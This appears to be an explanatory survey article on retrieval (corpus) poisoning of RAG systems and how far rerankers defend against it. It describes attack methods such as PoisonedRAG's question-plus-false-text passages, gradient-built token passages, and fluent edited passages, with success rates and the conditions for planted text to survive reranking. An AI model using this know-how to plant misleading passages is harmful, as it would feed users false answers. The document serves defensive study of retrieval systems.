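# Cross-encoder and language-model rerankers as a defense against retrieval poisoning

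## What are rerankers, and what is retrieval poisoning?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a document collection along with the question it has to answer. The passages supply facts that the model never learned or that changed after its training. Many RAG systems choose the passages in two steps. A fast retriever picks candidates from the whole collection, then a slower model, the reranker, compares the candidates with the question and keeps the best.

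Retrieval poisoning, also known as corpus poisoning, is an attack in which someone adds or edits documents in the collection so that the retriever returns them and the answer changes. The attacker may not need special access, since editing a wiki page or putting up a website that a crawler visits can be enough. Engineers added rerankers to improve search results, but a reranker might also filter out planted passages, because they have to get past it to reach the language model.

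### One question through the pipeline

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the two attacks described below, uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Before anyone asks it, the operator cuts the documents into passages, a step called chunking, because models accept inputs of limited length. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2020) used overlapping windows of ten sentences, with a new window starting every five sentences, and gave each document the score of its highest-scoring window.

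For each question, the retriever returns the *n* passages that look most relevant, called the candidate pool. The reranker reorders the pool, and the system keeps the top *k* passages. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives only those *k* passages and the question.

The size of the pool and the number of passages sent on from it vary a lot. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, described a pool of about a thousand passages, of which ten or fifty went on to the answering stage. Experiments with language-model rerankers mostly use a pool of 100. The default set-up of Zou and colleagues has no reranker, so the five passages most similar to the question go straight to the generator. Zou and colleagues therefore measured their well-known success rates on a one-stage system.

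### Why there are two stages

The usual retriever is a bi-encoder. An encoder E turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the relevance score is the similarity of two vectors, usually their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(E(q), E(d))$$

Here *q* is the query and *d* is the passage. Some systems use separate encoders for the two, but either way the passage's vector does not depend on the query, so the operator can compute and store the vectors for the whole collection in advance. When a query arrives, the system encodes only the query and looks up the nearest stored vectors.

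A cross-encoder takes a query and a passage together as one input and outputs a score, f(q, d). Because the input includes the query, a system cannot compute the score in advance. It must run the model again for each new query, on every passage it wants to score.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that a cross-encoder would take more than 50 hours to find the closest match to one new question among the 40 million questions on Quora. A bi-encoder with stored vectors and a good index takes a few milliseconds. This is why the bi-encoder searches millions of passages and the cross-encoder reads only a hundred or a thousand of them.

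What the slow model buys is a direct comparison of the two texts. In their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the general ranking function as

$$f(q,d) = g(\psi(q), \phi(d), \eta(q,d))$$

where ψ and φ extract features from the query and the passage separately, η extracts features from the pair, and g combines them all into a score. In a bi-encoder η is usually missing. Whatever matters about the passage has to fit into a vector that the encoder produced without knowing the question. Reimers and Gurevych saw the cost of this when they scored the similarity of arguments on topics absent from the training data: the cross-encoder's scores correlated with human judgments at 0.57, the bi-encoder's at 0.51.

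Many reranker experiments use BM25 instead of vectors for the first stage. BM25 is an older formula that scores passages by the query words they contain, so an attack on a bi-encoder may not affect it.

### Types of reranker

The BERT cross-encoder of Nogueira and Cho is the classic design. BERT is a 2018 Google model that turns text into vectors and does not write text itself. Query and passage go in together, up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a small network converts the vector at the first position into a probability that the passage is relevant. For the OpenAI question, a passage naming Sam Altman as chief executive might get 0.98 and a profile of Apple's management 0.05. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries, the reranker raised the mean reciprocal rank from 16.5 to 35.8 out of 100. (That measure averages one divided by the rank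 of the first relevant passage, and counts zero if there is none in the top ten.)

monoT5, the model of Nogueira and colleagues, gets its score from a model that does write text. They trained Google's T5 to continue the query and passage with the word "true" or "false". The score is the probability of "true" when only those two words compete, so the Altman passage ranks high if "true" is by far the likelier continuation.

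Language-model rerankers use a general-purpose model to do the ranking, often with no extra training. They work in four modes.

A **pointwise** reranker scores one passage at a time. Given the question and the Altman passage, the model outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the passage is relevant. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a "yes" scores 1 + p(yes) and a "no" scores 1 − p(no), so every yes ranks above every no. Reranking a pool of 100 passages takes 100 model calls. The scores must be comparable across passages, which is hard to achieve, and the method requires the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

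In **pairwise** reranking, the model compares two passages, say the Altman passage as A and the Apple profile as B, and picks the more relevant one. Qin and colleagues ran each pair twice with the order swapped, because language models can be sensitive to position, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. A passage earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Comparing all pairs among 100 passages this way takes 9,900 model calls, though sorting algorithms need far fewer.

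A **listwise** reranker gets a numbered list of passages and writes out an order, such as 2 > 3 > 1. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced a version of this for ChatGPT and GPT-4. A hundred passages did not fit into one prompt, so the method sorted 20 at a time, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places after each call. This takes nine calls, and a passage in last place can reach first if it lands in the upper half of every window on the way. The reranking package *RankLLM* (2025) implements the same kind of window. Models sometimes left passages out, listed one twice or refused the task, which are problems that don't arise with scores.

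**Setwise.** In *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) proposed showing the model a small group of texts, such as the Altman passage, the Apple profile and a news item about OpenAI's board, and having it name only the most relevant one. A sorting algorithm such as heapsort builds the ranking from many such choices. This takes fewer calls than pairwise ranking and shorter inputs than listwise ranking, according to the follow-up paper *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025).

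Computing time still limits these methods. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured setwise ranking with groups of three and heapsort on nine open-weight models. Finding the top ten of 100 candidates took about 123 comparisons and 24 seconds per query on one high-end graphics processor. Models that accept long inputs can now take the whole pool at once and find the top ten in ten comparisons, though each comparison is much longer.

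These rerankers all improve on keyword search by a wide margin. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports results on the 2019 test queries of the TREC Deep Learning track, a standard benchmark, using nDCG@10, a 0-to-1 measure of how well the top ten results are ordered. BM25 scored 0.51. Reranking the same 100 candidates raised the score to 0.71 with BERT, 0.72 with the largest monoT5 and 0.76 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is from 2023, but the results show that BERT, a small cross-encoder, already achieved most of the gain.

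### What the attacker has to achieve

Zou and colleagues give two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The *retrieval condition* is that the passage is among those the generator sees. The *generation condition* is that the generator gives the attacker's answer when it has that passage as context. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. For example, the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer.

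With a reranker, a poisoned passage must meet two conditions to be retrieved. It must first enter the pool of *n* candidates based on its vector similarity to the query, then rank among the top *k* under f(q, d), a different scoring function that the attacker may not have planned for.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, went after retrieval alone. Earlier attacks had mostly edited passages to raise their rank for one query or a few. Zhong's group wanted a single passage that a bi-encoder would return for a great many queries, including ones the attacker had never seen. They looked for the token sequence with the highest average similarity to a set of training queries Q:

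$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E(q)^{\top} E(a')$$

The search starts from an ordinary passage and swaps one token at a time, using the encoder's gradients (which show how a small change in the input moves the score) to choose replacements. After 5,000 steps, the result is a string of 50 tokens that no longer reads like natural text. Against Contriever, a bi-encoder trained without labeled data, one such passage reached the top 20 for 84% of test queries on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia as the collection. For bi-encoders trained on labeled questions, the figure was 1% or less. With 500 passages, every bi-encoder tested returned at least one of them for at least half of the queries. BM25 returned none of the passages in a test with 50.

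The 2024 attack of Zou and colleagues steers the generator toward an answer the attacker chooses, which feeding it gibberish does not do by itself. The planted passage is readable and has two parts, an opening that gets it retrieved and a short false text that supports the attacker's answer. In the simplest version, the opening is just the question. In the running example, the question is followed by a few plausible sentences about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

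Their comparison on Natural Questions separates the two conditions. They planted five texts per question in a collection of 2.7 million, and the retriever returned five texts for each question. The middle column shows the share of those returned texts that were planted.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved places | Generator gives the attacker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 1.00 | 0.03 |
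| Gradient-built tokens (Zhong and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False text alone | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Question plus false text | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The pattern depends on the dataset. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the false text alone filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time.

The 97% also comes from conditions that favor the attacker, since planted text fills nearly the whole context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested the same attack with one planted passage per question, and it succeeded in 52% to 75% of cases on Natural Questions, depending on the version of the attack and the OpenAI model that wrote the answer. A single passage of the paper's own design succeeded in 85% to 97% of cases. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented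 Generation* and found that attacks which do well on the standard question sets are markedly weaker on expanded versions of them. The early success rates are therefore best read as what an attack can do under favorable conditions.

### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker can inspect the target model's parameters and use them to compute gradients. This is realistic for many systems, because they use a retriever that anyone can download. A *black-box* attacker cannot see the parameters. Zou and colleagues use the term strictly, for someone who cannot even send queries to the retriever, while security researchers often let a black-box attacker try inputs and observe the outputs. Putting the question at the front of the passage works even under the strict definition, because it requires no knowledge of the retriever.

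An attacker with *surrogate* access optimizes against a different model and hopes that the result transfers to the real one. Gradient-built tokens mostly failed to transfer. Zhong and colleagues found that passages built against one version of Contriever affected fewer than 0.5% of queries on another version, and none on a different family of bi-encoders. The attack also needs sample queries, and *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the original attack assumes a complete training set of them.

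### How studies measure success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which differs between studies. Zou and colleagues count an attempt as successful when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the generator's output. That rule would also count an answer that mentions Tim Cook only to deny the claim, so they checked it by hand. The manual rates were close but often slightly lower, such as 92% instead of 97% with GPT-4. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, study rerankers without a generator. They count an attempt as successful when the tampered passage becomes the reranker's top choice, and they exclude cases with no valid output, so their rates can't be compared directly with those of Zou and colleagues.

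HR@10, the hit rate, is the share of queries for which at least one planted passage is in the top ten. Zhong and colleagues report the same quantity for the top 20. The hit rate measures whether a planted passage reached the top results, but not how the generator used it.

nDCG@10 measures the quality of the ranking as a whole. Each relevant passage in the top ten adds its relevance grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the total is then divided by the best total that any ordering could reach. With a single relevant passage the score is 1 if that passage comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0 if it falls out of the top ten. Yin and colleagues use the drop in nDCG@10 between a clean and an attacked run as their measure of damage. It can miss an attack completely. A false passage that slips into tenth place, below everything relevant, leaves nDCG@10 where it was, but it counts as a full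 hit in HR@10, and with *k* = 10 the generator will read it.

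## Why might a reranker reject a passage that fooled the retriever?

A reranker differs from the retriever in two ways that may help it reject a poisoned passage. A cross-encoder compares the words of the query with the words of the passage, while a bi-encoder compares only one vector for each. The reranker is also a separate model, so a passage tuned to the retriever may not score well on it. These differences should give some protection, but mostly against passages that make no sense to a reader.

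### How noise passes a bi-encoder and fails a cross-encoder

The attack of Zhong and colleagues maximizes a passage's average similarity to a set of queries Q. Because the dot product is linear, that average equals the similarity to a single point, the mean of the query vectors:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q)^{\top}E(a) = \bar{e}^{\top}E(a), \qquad \bar{e} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q)$$

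The attacker doesn't have to match any particular question. Any string of tokens, even an unreadable one, will work if its vector extends far enough in the direction of the mean query vector. To cover more queries, Zhong's group sorted them into clusters with similar vectors and built one passage per cluster. Against Contriever, using ten passages instead of one raised the share of affected Natural Questions queries to 98%.

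The attack works best when each passage has a single vector. ColBERT, a retriever that keeps many vectors per text, was harder to attack. Fifty planted passages of 50 tokens each reached its top 20 for 11.5% of queries, compared with 80.9% for a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. But longer passages raised the ColBERT figure to 20.1%, and one of the single-vector retrievers was about as hard to attack, at 18.8%. ColBERT's finer comparison of the texts probably explains only part of its resistance.

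A cross-encoder stores no passage vector for an attacker to target. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) examined how a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO scores passages. They ran it on pairs of nearly identical passages, one of which had an extra query word, and copied the activity of individual components from one run into the other to see which ones changed the score. Some attention heads (the parts of the model that pass information between words) match each query word with the same word or a similar one in the passage. Each repetition adds less to the score, and long passages score somewhat lower. Four heads in a later layer then appear to add up the matches, giving more weight to rare words. This method is close to BM25, but it also counts words of similar meaning.

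A noise passage that shares nothing with the question gives these heads little to match, so it should score badly. Consistent with this, BM25 itself returned none of Zhong's passages. However, the analysis covers only parts of one small model, and the mechanism can be exploited by repeating the question's words. One of the test pairs adds the word "Quebec" to the end of a sentence about Quebec, and additions like this raise the score. A planted passage that opens with the question contains every word of it, so it could score well too.

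Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that rerankers also favor passages that are coherent on their own and answer the question. A comparison in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) partly supports this. In one set-up, a reranker reordered ten candidates, one of which contained attack text. The attacked document ranked seventh or eighth on average with the three gradient-based attacks, and a little below third with the other four. But with all seven attacks, the document ranked higher with the reranker than without it, so the reranker did not reject even the gradient-built text in the way the argument predicts.

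Some of the credit that rerankers get may belong to chunking. Nie and colleagues define a *signal retention rate*, which compares the best chunk *c* of a planted document *D* with the whole document:

$$\mathrm{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c}\,\mathrm{sim}(q,c)}{\mathrm{sim}(q,D)}$$

With chunks of 128 characters, the median for the attack of Zou and colleagues was 0.319, so chunking removed about two thirds of the document's similarity to the query. Both similarities in the formula come from the retriever, so this loss happens before reranking. An experiment that adds chunking and reranking together can't measure how much each contributed.

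### Whether tuning carries over to another model

Zhong's passages almost never worked on another retriever, but later attacks transfer better. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) found that transfer is often limited but does occur between related models, including the two versions of Contriever, where Zhong's group had found almost no transfer. The passages in *POISONCRAFT* (2025) were less successful on other retrievers but still worked, even on three commercial embedding models from OpenAI.

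The most relevant result for rerankers is in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), whose passages transferred very well to retrievers that match keywords. The paper's explanation is that the passages usually contain important words from the query. A cross-encoder that works the way Lu and colleagues describe would also give a passage a higher score for those words. All of these tests measured transfer from one retriever to another, so they are only indirect evidence about rerankers. They do suggest that a reranker's protection depends less on its being a different model than on whether the passage contains anything that most models would score as relevant.

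### The survival condition

Let P be the candidate pool, the retriever's top *n* for the query *q*. Leaving ties aside, a planted passage *p* reaches the generator if and only if

$$p \in P \quad \text{and} \quad \big|\{d \in P : f(q,d) > f(q,p)\}\big| < k$$

*p* must be in the pool, and the reranker must score fewer than *k* other candidates above it. Nie and colleagues express the same condition as a top selection from within a larger one.

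The reranker has no fixed score that separates safe passages from unsafe ones, so a planted passage only has to outscore the *k*-th best of its competitors. That is hard if the collection has many good passages on the question, but a mediocre fake can get in if the question is obscure and has only one or two genuine passages.

The following example and its numbers are invented. The question is again who runs OpenAI, with *n* = 100 and *k* = 5. The attacker has planted a noise passage and two fluent passages, A and B, that name Tim Cook. The scores are raw model outputs, which can be negative.

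| Passage | Retriever's rank | Reranker's score | Final place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | 2 | 8.1 | 1 |
| False answer A | 3 | 7.8 | 2 |
| Genuine | 5 | 7.6 | 3 |
| Genuine | 4 | 7.0 | 4 |
| False answer B | 60 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Genuine | 8 | 6.4 | out |
| Genuine | 12 | 5.9 | out |
| Token noise | 1 | −3.2 | out |

In line with the argument, the reranker moves the noise passage from first place out of the top results. It doesn't stop A, which rises from third to second. It also lets in B, which the retriever ranked 60th. Without reranking, B would have been harmless because the generator would have received only the retriever's top five.

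The reranker replaces a gibberish passage, which would rarely change the answer, with a second passage that supports the attacker's claim, so the generator still gets two planted passages. A defender who measured only how often the gibberish got through would miss this and report a complete success.

### Relevance and truth

A and B score well because a reranker measures relevance. It is trained on passages labeled as relevant or irrelevant to a query, and a passage saying that Tim Cook runs OpenAI is on topic and answers the question directly, so it scores 7.8. The matching process that Lu and colleagues traced has no step that checks whether a claim is true, though they did not look at the whole model. Nie and colleagues say rerankers favor passages that are coherent, self-contained and answer the question, but a false passage can have all of these qualities.

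In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested two ordinary rerankers against several attacks, with one poisoned document per question. They found that attack success stayed largely unchanged, and attributed this to rerankers being built for relevance to the question. However, their set-up made the attacker's task easier, because the reranker kept five of the retriever's ten candidates and a planted passage only had to rank in the top half. Cutting 100 candidates to five would have been harder for the attacker.

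A language model can score more than relevance. The prompt in *Relevance Isn't All You Need* (2025) has the model discard passages with low relevance and then rate the rest for authoritativeness, balance and depth of reasoning. This separates relevance from quality, but the model still has to estimate a poisoned passage's authority from text the attacker wrote.

Rerankers can also misjudge relevance on unfamiliar material. In *SciRet* (2026), a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO reordered results from a collection of scientific texts. The share of relevant passages in the top five fell from 0.600 to 0.404 in one test and to 0.368 in a larger one. Each genuine passage that the reranker wrongly moves down leaves a planted passage with one fewer competitor.

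### Do the two stages make the same mistakes?

If the retriever and the reranker made independent errors, an attacker's chance of fooling both would be the product of the chances of fooling each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the attacker's passages would enter the pool and 30% would score high enough in the reranker to reach the top five. With independent errors, 9% would get through both stages. If the same passages fooled both models, 30% would get through, and the reranker would add no protection.

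A passage that fools the retriever may also fool the reranker, because many retrievers and rerankers learn from the same data, very often MS MARCO. Some retrievers also learn by distillation, in which they are trained to reproduce a cross-encoder's scores. If that cross-encoder overrates a certain kind of passage, the retriever may learn to overrate it too.

The evidence that rerankers share retrievers' errors is indirect. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) tested the same language-model reranker with two retrievers. Reranking BM25's results improved nDCG@10 by 0.197 on a standard set of test queries. Reranking the results of E5, a strong bi-encoder, improved it by only 0.013 on those queries and made the ranking slightly worse on a set of scientific claims. The reranker may share E5's errors, but the paper's explanation, which fits the results equally well, is that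 E5 left few errors to correct.

*Inferential Question Answering* (2026) comes closer to showing a weakness that retrievers and rerankers share. It tested both on passages that support an answer but leave the reader to infer it. Five rerankers improved only marginally on the retrievers, and further training of monoT5 on the task made it worse. Both stages therefore underrated the same kind of good passage, but this doesn't show that they would both overrate a bad one, as an attacker needs.

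*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that rerankers and retrievers don't make all the same mistakes. The study gave rerankers thousands of candidates instead of the usual hundred and found *phantom hits*, irrelevant documents that a reranker placed near the top for no visible reason. For one query, a medical claim about children in Gabon with a rare syndrome, a commercial reranker put a text about a mouse model of cancer and a dishwashing apparatus in fourth place. The retriever, an OpenAI embedding model, had ranked that text 4,616th.

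The retriever and the reranker do not always fail on the same passages, which helps a defender. But the reranker also makes errors of its own, so it is not just a stricter version of the retriever. In phantom hits, it gives high scores to irrelevant passages that the retriever's ranking would have kept out of an ordinary candidate pool.

Reranking sometimes leaves part of the retriever's order unchanged. The listwise language-model reranker that Jacob and colleagues used produced unusable output about 5% of the time with pools of 100, and their program then kept the retriever's order for that window. A planted passage at the top of the window would have stayed there.

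None of these studies attacked a retriever and then compared rerankers that share its training data with rerankers that don't, which is the test needed to settle the matter for planted passages. Until someone runs it, the most plausible guess is that whether the two stages fail together depends on the type of passage. Token noise exploits quirks of one encoder, so it should rarely fool both. Fluent text that repeats the question and answers it is more likely to fool both, because it has the features that both models learned to score highly.

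### How deep should the candidate pool be?

False answer B reached the top five because the pool had 100 places. With *n* = 50, the retriever would have excluded it, and the genuine passage that scored 6.4 would have taken fifth place. A deeper pool lets an attacker succeed with a passage that matches the query less closely, as long as the reranker scores it highly.

Passing more candidates to the reranker can also work against the attacker. If the reranker scores each passage separately, an extra candidate either outscores a planted passage already in the pool or makes no difference to it. (This is less certain with listwise rerankers, since the order can depend on what else is in the list.) A deeper pool therefore makes it harder for the planted passages that the retriever ranks highest to succeed, but it also lets lower-ranked ones reach the reranker. Which effect is larger depends on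 whether the lower ranks hold good genuine passages.

In a test on scientific literature, *CoRank* (2025) examined 58 cases in which an ordinary reranker had missed a relevant paper. In 57 of them, the retriever had ranked the paper outside its top 20. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) studied searches for things people only half remember. By moving the right item up from deeper in the pool, monoT5 raised the share of searches with that item in the top ten from 0.54 to 0.65. The best depth was 50, and candidates from 100 to 300 added more noise than relevant results.

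How much depth is worth having varies by query. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, sampled 1,000 MS MARCO queries and used a language model to label the relevance of the results. For each query they looked for the shallowest depth that gives the best top ten:

$$d^{\star}(q) = \min\{m : \mu(m) = \max_{j}\mu(j)\}$$

Here μ(m) is the quality of the top ten after reranking *m* candidates, measured like nDCG@10 but without dividing by the best possible total. Some queries kept improving with depth, others leveled off early, and some got worse. Choosing the best depth for each query would have improved quality by more than 7% over a fixed depth of 1,000 while reranking a fifth as many passages. This gain is an upper limit because choosing the best depth requires labels that a live system doesn't have. With a strong first stage, the average best depth was about 20.

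Jacob and colleagues saw the same problem at larger depths. On academic datasets, reranking improved recall at some depth in 85% of their experiments. But in more than half of all the experiments, reranking went from beating the retriever alone to doing worse than it by the greatest depth tested. A listwise language model held up better than the cross-encoders. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small cross-encoder made little difference with ten candidates and made results worse with 100. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that answers stopped improving after 30 reranked documents on one benchmark and 40 on another.

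These depth experiments show that a system with a strong retriever can often cut its pool to a few dozen candidates with little loss of quality. They included no attacker, so they don't show how many planted passages the cut would keep out. With a weak retriever, the cut reduces quality more. On the company datasets that Jacob and colleagues used, reranked BM25 results kept improving as the pool grew.

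Zheng and colleagues recommend retrieving at least twice as many passages as the generator will receive, so that an attacker who plants enough text to fill the generator's context still doesn't hold a majority of the candidates. This makes sense for their defense, which compares the candidates with one another. But an ordinary cross-encoder scores each passage separately, so a majority of genuine passages doesn't help it. If the generator receives five passages and five fluent fakes outscore every genuine one, it will receive only fakes, however large the pool is.

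## How far do rerankers reduce attacks that ignore them?

Published results range widely. In two experiments that added only a reranker, the attacker's success rate fell by 5 and 11 percentage points. A third experiment also added chunking, and the success rate of a well-known attack fell by 75 points. In all three, the attacker had prepared the passages without accounting for a reranker.

### Adding only a reranker

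*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested planted passages that read naturally. The attack takes the genuine passage that the retriever ranks first for a question, changes some of its words and adds a sentence asserting the attacker's answer. For the OpenAI question, the result might be an ordinary paragraph about the company with one false sentence about Tim Cook. The word changes keep the passage's vector close to the query's despite the added sentence. The planted passage reached the retriever's top ten for 84.6% of questions with the word changes and for 38.2% without them. The attack also limits *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The planted passages averaged 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages and 847 for passages built with Zhong and colleagues' method.

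The retriever was Contriever, and the attacker had full access to it. Qian used 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 361,000 passages, with one planted passage per question. The reranker was MiniLM-L6-v2, a small cross-encoder with 22 million parameters. The main text does not give the pool size *n*. The generator, Llama-2-7B-Chat, received five passages, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. "Hybrid" in the table means the first stage combined BM25 with the bi-encoder.

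| Pipeline | Planted passage in top 5 | Planted passage in top 10 | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bi-encoder alone | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Bi-encoder and reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Hybrid and reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

The reranker lowered HR@10 by 11.4 points and the attack success rate by 10.7. The generator received only five passages, so the top-five hit rate is more informative here than HR@10. The top-five hit rate and the attack success rate both fell by 19%. In all four pipelines, the success rate was 75% to 77% of the top-five hit rate. The reranker therefore seems to have protected the answers only by removing planted passages, and those that got through misled the generator about as often as before.

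Hybrid retrieval alone lowered the attack success rate by 5.2 points. Adding the reranker brought the total reduction to 16.0 points, almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. This is consistent with BM25 and the cross-encoder stopping mostly different passages.

Larger rerankers did somewhat better. With the bi-encoder as the first stage, a 33-million-parameter version of MiniLM reduced HR@10 to 68.9%, and the 220-million-parameter monoT5-base reduced it to 68.4%. The half-point difference is too small to mean much, but monoT5-base added 340 milliseconds per query, compared with 180 for the larger MiniLM. Qian reports only hit rates for these two models, so their effect on the answers is unknown.

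Some other changes to the system reduced the attack at least as much as the small reranker did:

- When the target system used a different retriever from the one the attacker had tuned the passages to, HR@10 averaged 64.7% across five retrievers, with no reranker at all.
- Enlarging the collection to 21 million passages lowered the success rate to 41.5% on a sample of 1,500 questions, the same rate as with hybrid retrieval and the reranker.
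- Having the generator answer from each of the five passages separately, then taking a majority vote, lowered it to 38.2%. Adding this vote to hybrid retrieval and the reranker brought it down to 25.6%, but responses took about six times as long.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a reranker with no other defense, using Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack in the set-up described earlier, with one planted passage and five of ten candidates kept. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator, a BGE reranker lowered the attack's success rate from 29.3% to 24.7%. This reduction of about a sixth is close to the 19% in Qian's test, although the two tests used different attacks, generators and rerankers.

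### Adding chunking and a reranker together

Nie and colleagues ran three existing attacks on two pipelines. One had only a retriever and a generator. The other also cut the documents into chunks and reranked the retrieved chunks.

Nie and colleagues tested three attacks. The first is a version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever. The second, Joint-GCG, uses gradients from both the retriever and the generator. In the third, from *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the attacker finds out which outside sources a RAG system cites and publishes false documents on them. The table shows success rates with GPT-4o as the generator, before and after Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking.

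| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% → 13.25% | 87.56% → 16.71% | 85.30% → 15.31% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.17% → 15.13% | 85.27% → 15.25% | 89.28% → 15.70% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% → 32.16% | 93.75% → 34.75% | 90.10% → 35.75% |

Five other generators showed much the same pattern. No existing attack succeeded more than 37% of the time in the full pipeline. Without an attack, GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions was almost the same in both pipelines (46.2% and 45.1%), so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the lower attack success rates.

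These reductions are far larger than those in the reranker-only tests. They are also larger than one would expect from Choi and colleagues, who described their own proposed reranking method as offering minimal protection against unforeseen attacks.

The study used three retrievers (Contriever, ANCE and DPR) and two rerankers (monoT5 and a BGE model), but the comparison doesn't identify which pair produced these figures. The paper also omits the values of *n* and *k* and the number of documents the attacker planted.

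Nie and colleagues blame the collapse partly on chunking, because the attacker tunes a whole document but the pipeline scores pieces of it. The signal retention rate measures how much of a document's similarity to the query its best chunk keeps. Nie and colleagues treat a rate of 0.70 as the survival threshold, the level at which rerankers reliably moved a chunk into the final selection. With 128-character chunks, the median rate was about 0.3 for all three attacks, and every planted document fell below the threshold. With 512-character chunks, the medians were about 0.39 higher, or roughly 0.7.

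A document that fits into a single chunk has a retention rate of 1, so the typical planted document in this test must have been longer than 512 characters. A planted question followed by two or three sentences would often fit into one chunk of that size, so chunking would not lower its retention rate.

The figures for 128-character chunks are harder to explain. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) confirmed from the released code that PoisonedRAG's passages open with the target question. Questions in Natural Questions are short, so the first chunk should normally contain the whole question. That chunk should be at least as similar to the query as the full document is, which would put the retention rate near or above 1, but Nie and colleagues report a median of 0.32 for PoisonedRAG.

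Some defense evaluations may have tested a different version of the attack. According to Kumar and Sahaym, the archive released with PoisonedRAG contains the generated false text without the target question, so planting the archived text unchanged is a different attack from the one in the paper. Of the 21 published defense evaluations they surveyed, eight verifiably used passages containing the question, and six others did not publish enough material to tell. Omitting the question hardly affects the retriever, since 93% of the passages were still retrieved for their target question after Kumar and Sahaym deleted it. The omission could matter more to a cross-encoder that rewards matching words.

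### How much of the fall is due to the reranker?

Measuring the reranker's share would require four runs: with neither stage, with chunking only, with reranking only and with both. Nie and colleagues' tables compare only the runs with neither stage and with both, so the reranker should not get sole credit for the 75 points.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the reranker contributed a good deal. Nie and colleagues also designed an attack to withstand both chunking and reranking, and its success rate fell from 92% to 56% when they removed the part aimed at the reranker. Those passages could still withstand chunking, so the reranker probably caused most of the drop.

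The chunk size also suggests that the reranker contributed to PoisonedRAG's low success rate. The main comparison probably used 512-character chunks, because the new attack's success rate there matches the rates reported for that size and not those for smaller chunks. At 512 characters, the typical planted document kept about 70% of its similarity to the query. That loss seems too small to bring PoisonedRAG's success rate down to 13% without the reranker.

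*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, also reports that reranking can strongly reduce the effectiveness of earlier attacks, though the paper's own attack can get past it. This claim comes from the paper's summary for general readers, which mentions reranking but not chunking. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether "strongly" means something like Qian's 19% or an almost complete failure of the attacks.

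### Gradient-built passages

Token noise should be the easiest kind of passage for a reranker to reject, but the tests provide little direct evidence of this. Qian ran Zhong's attack and GASLITE, a newer gradient-based attack, with one planted passage per question. HR@10 was 72.3% for Zhong's attack and 76.8% for GASLITE. These runs had no reranker, so they show only how many planted passages would have reached one.

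Results will probably differ between the two attacks. GASLITE's passages had a perplexity of 38.6, not far from ordinary text, so a reranker that penalizes incoherence would penalize them less. They may also enter a reranker's pool more often than their hit rate would lead one to expect. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* found that the attack consistently pushed its passages toward the top results even when they missed the top ten, and a pool of 100 would include many of these passages.

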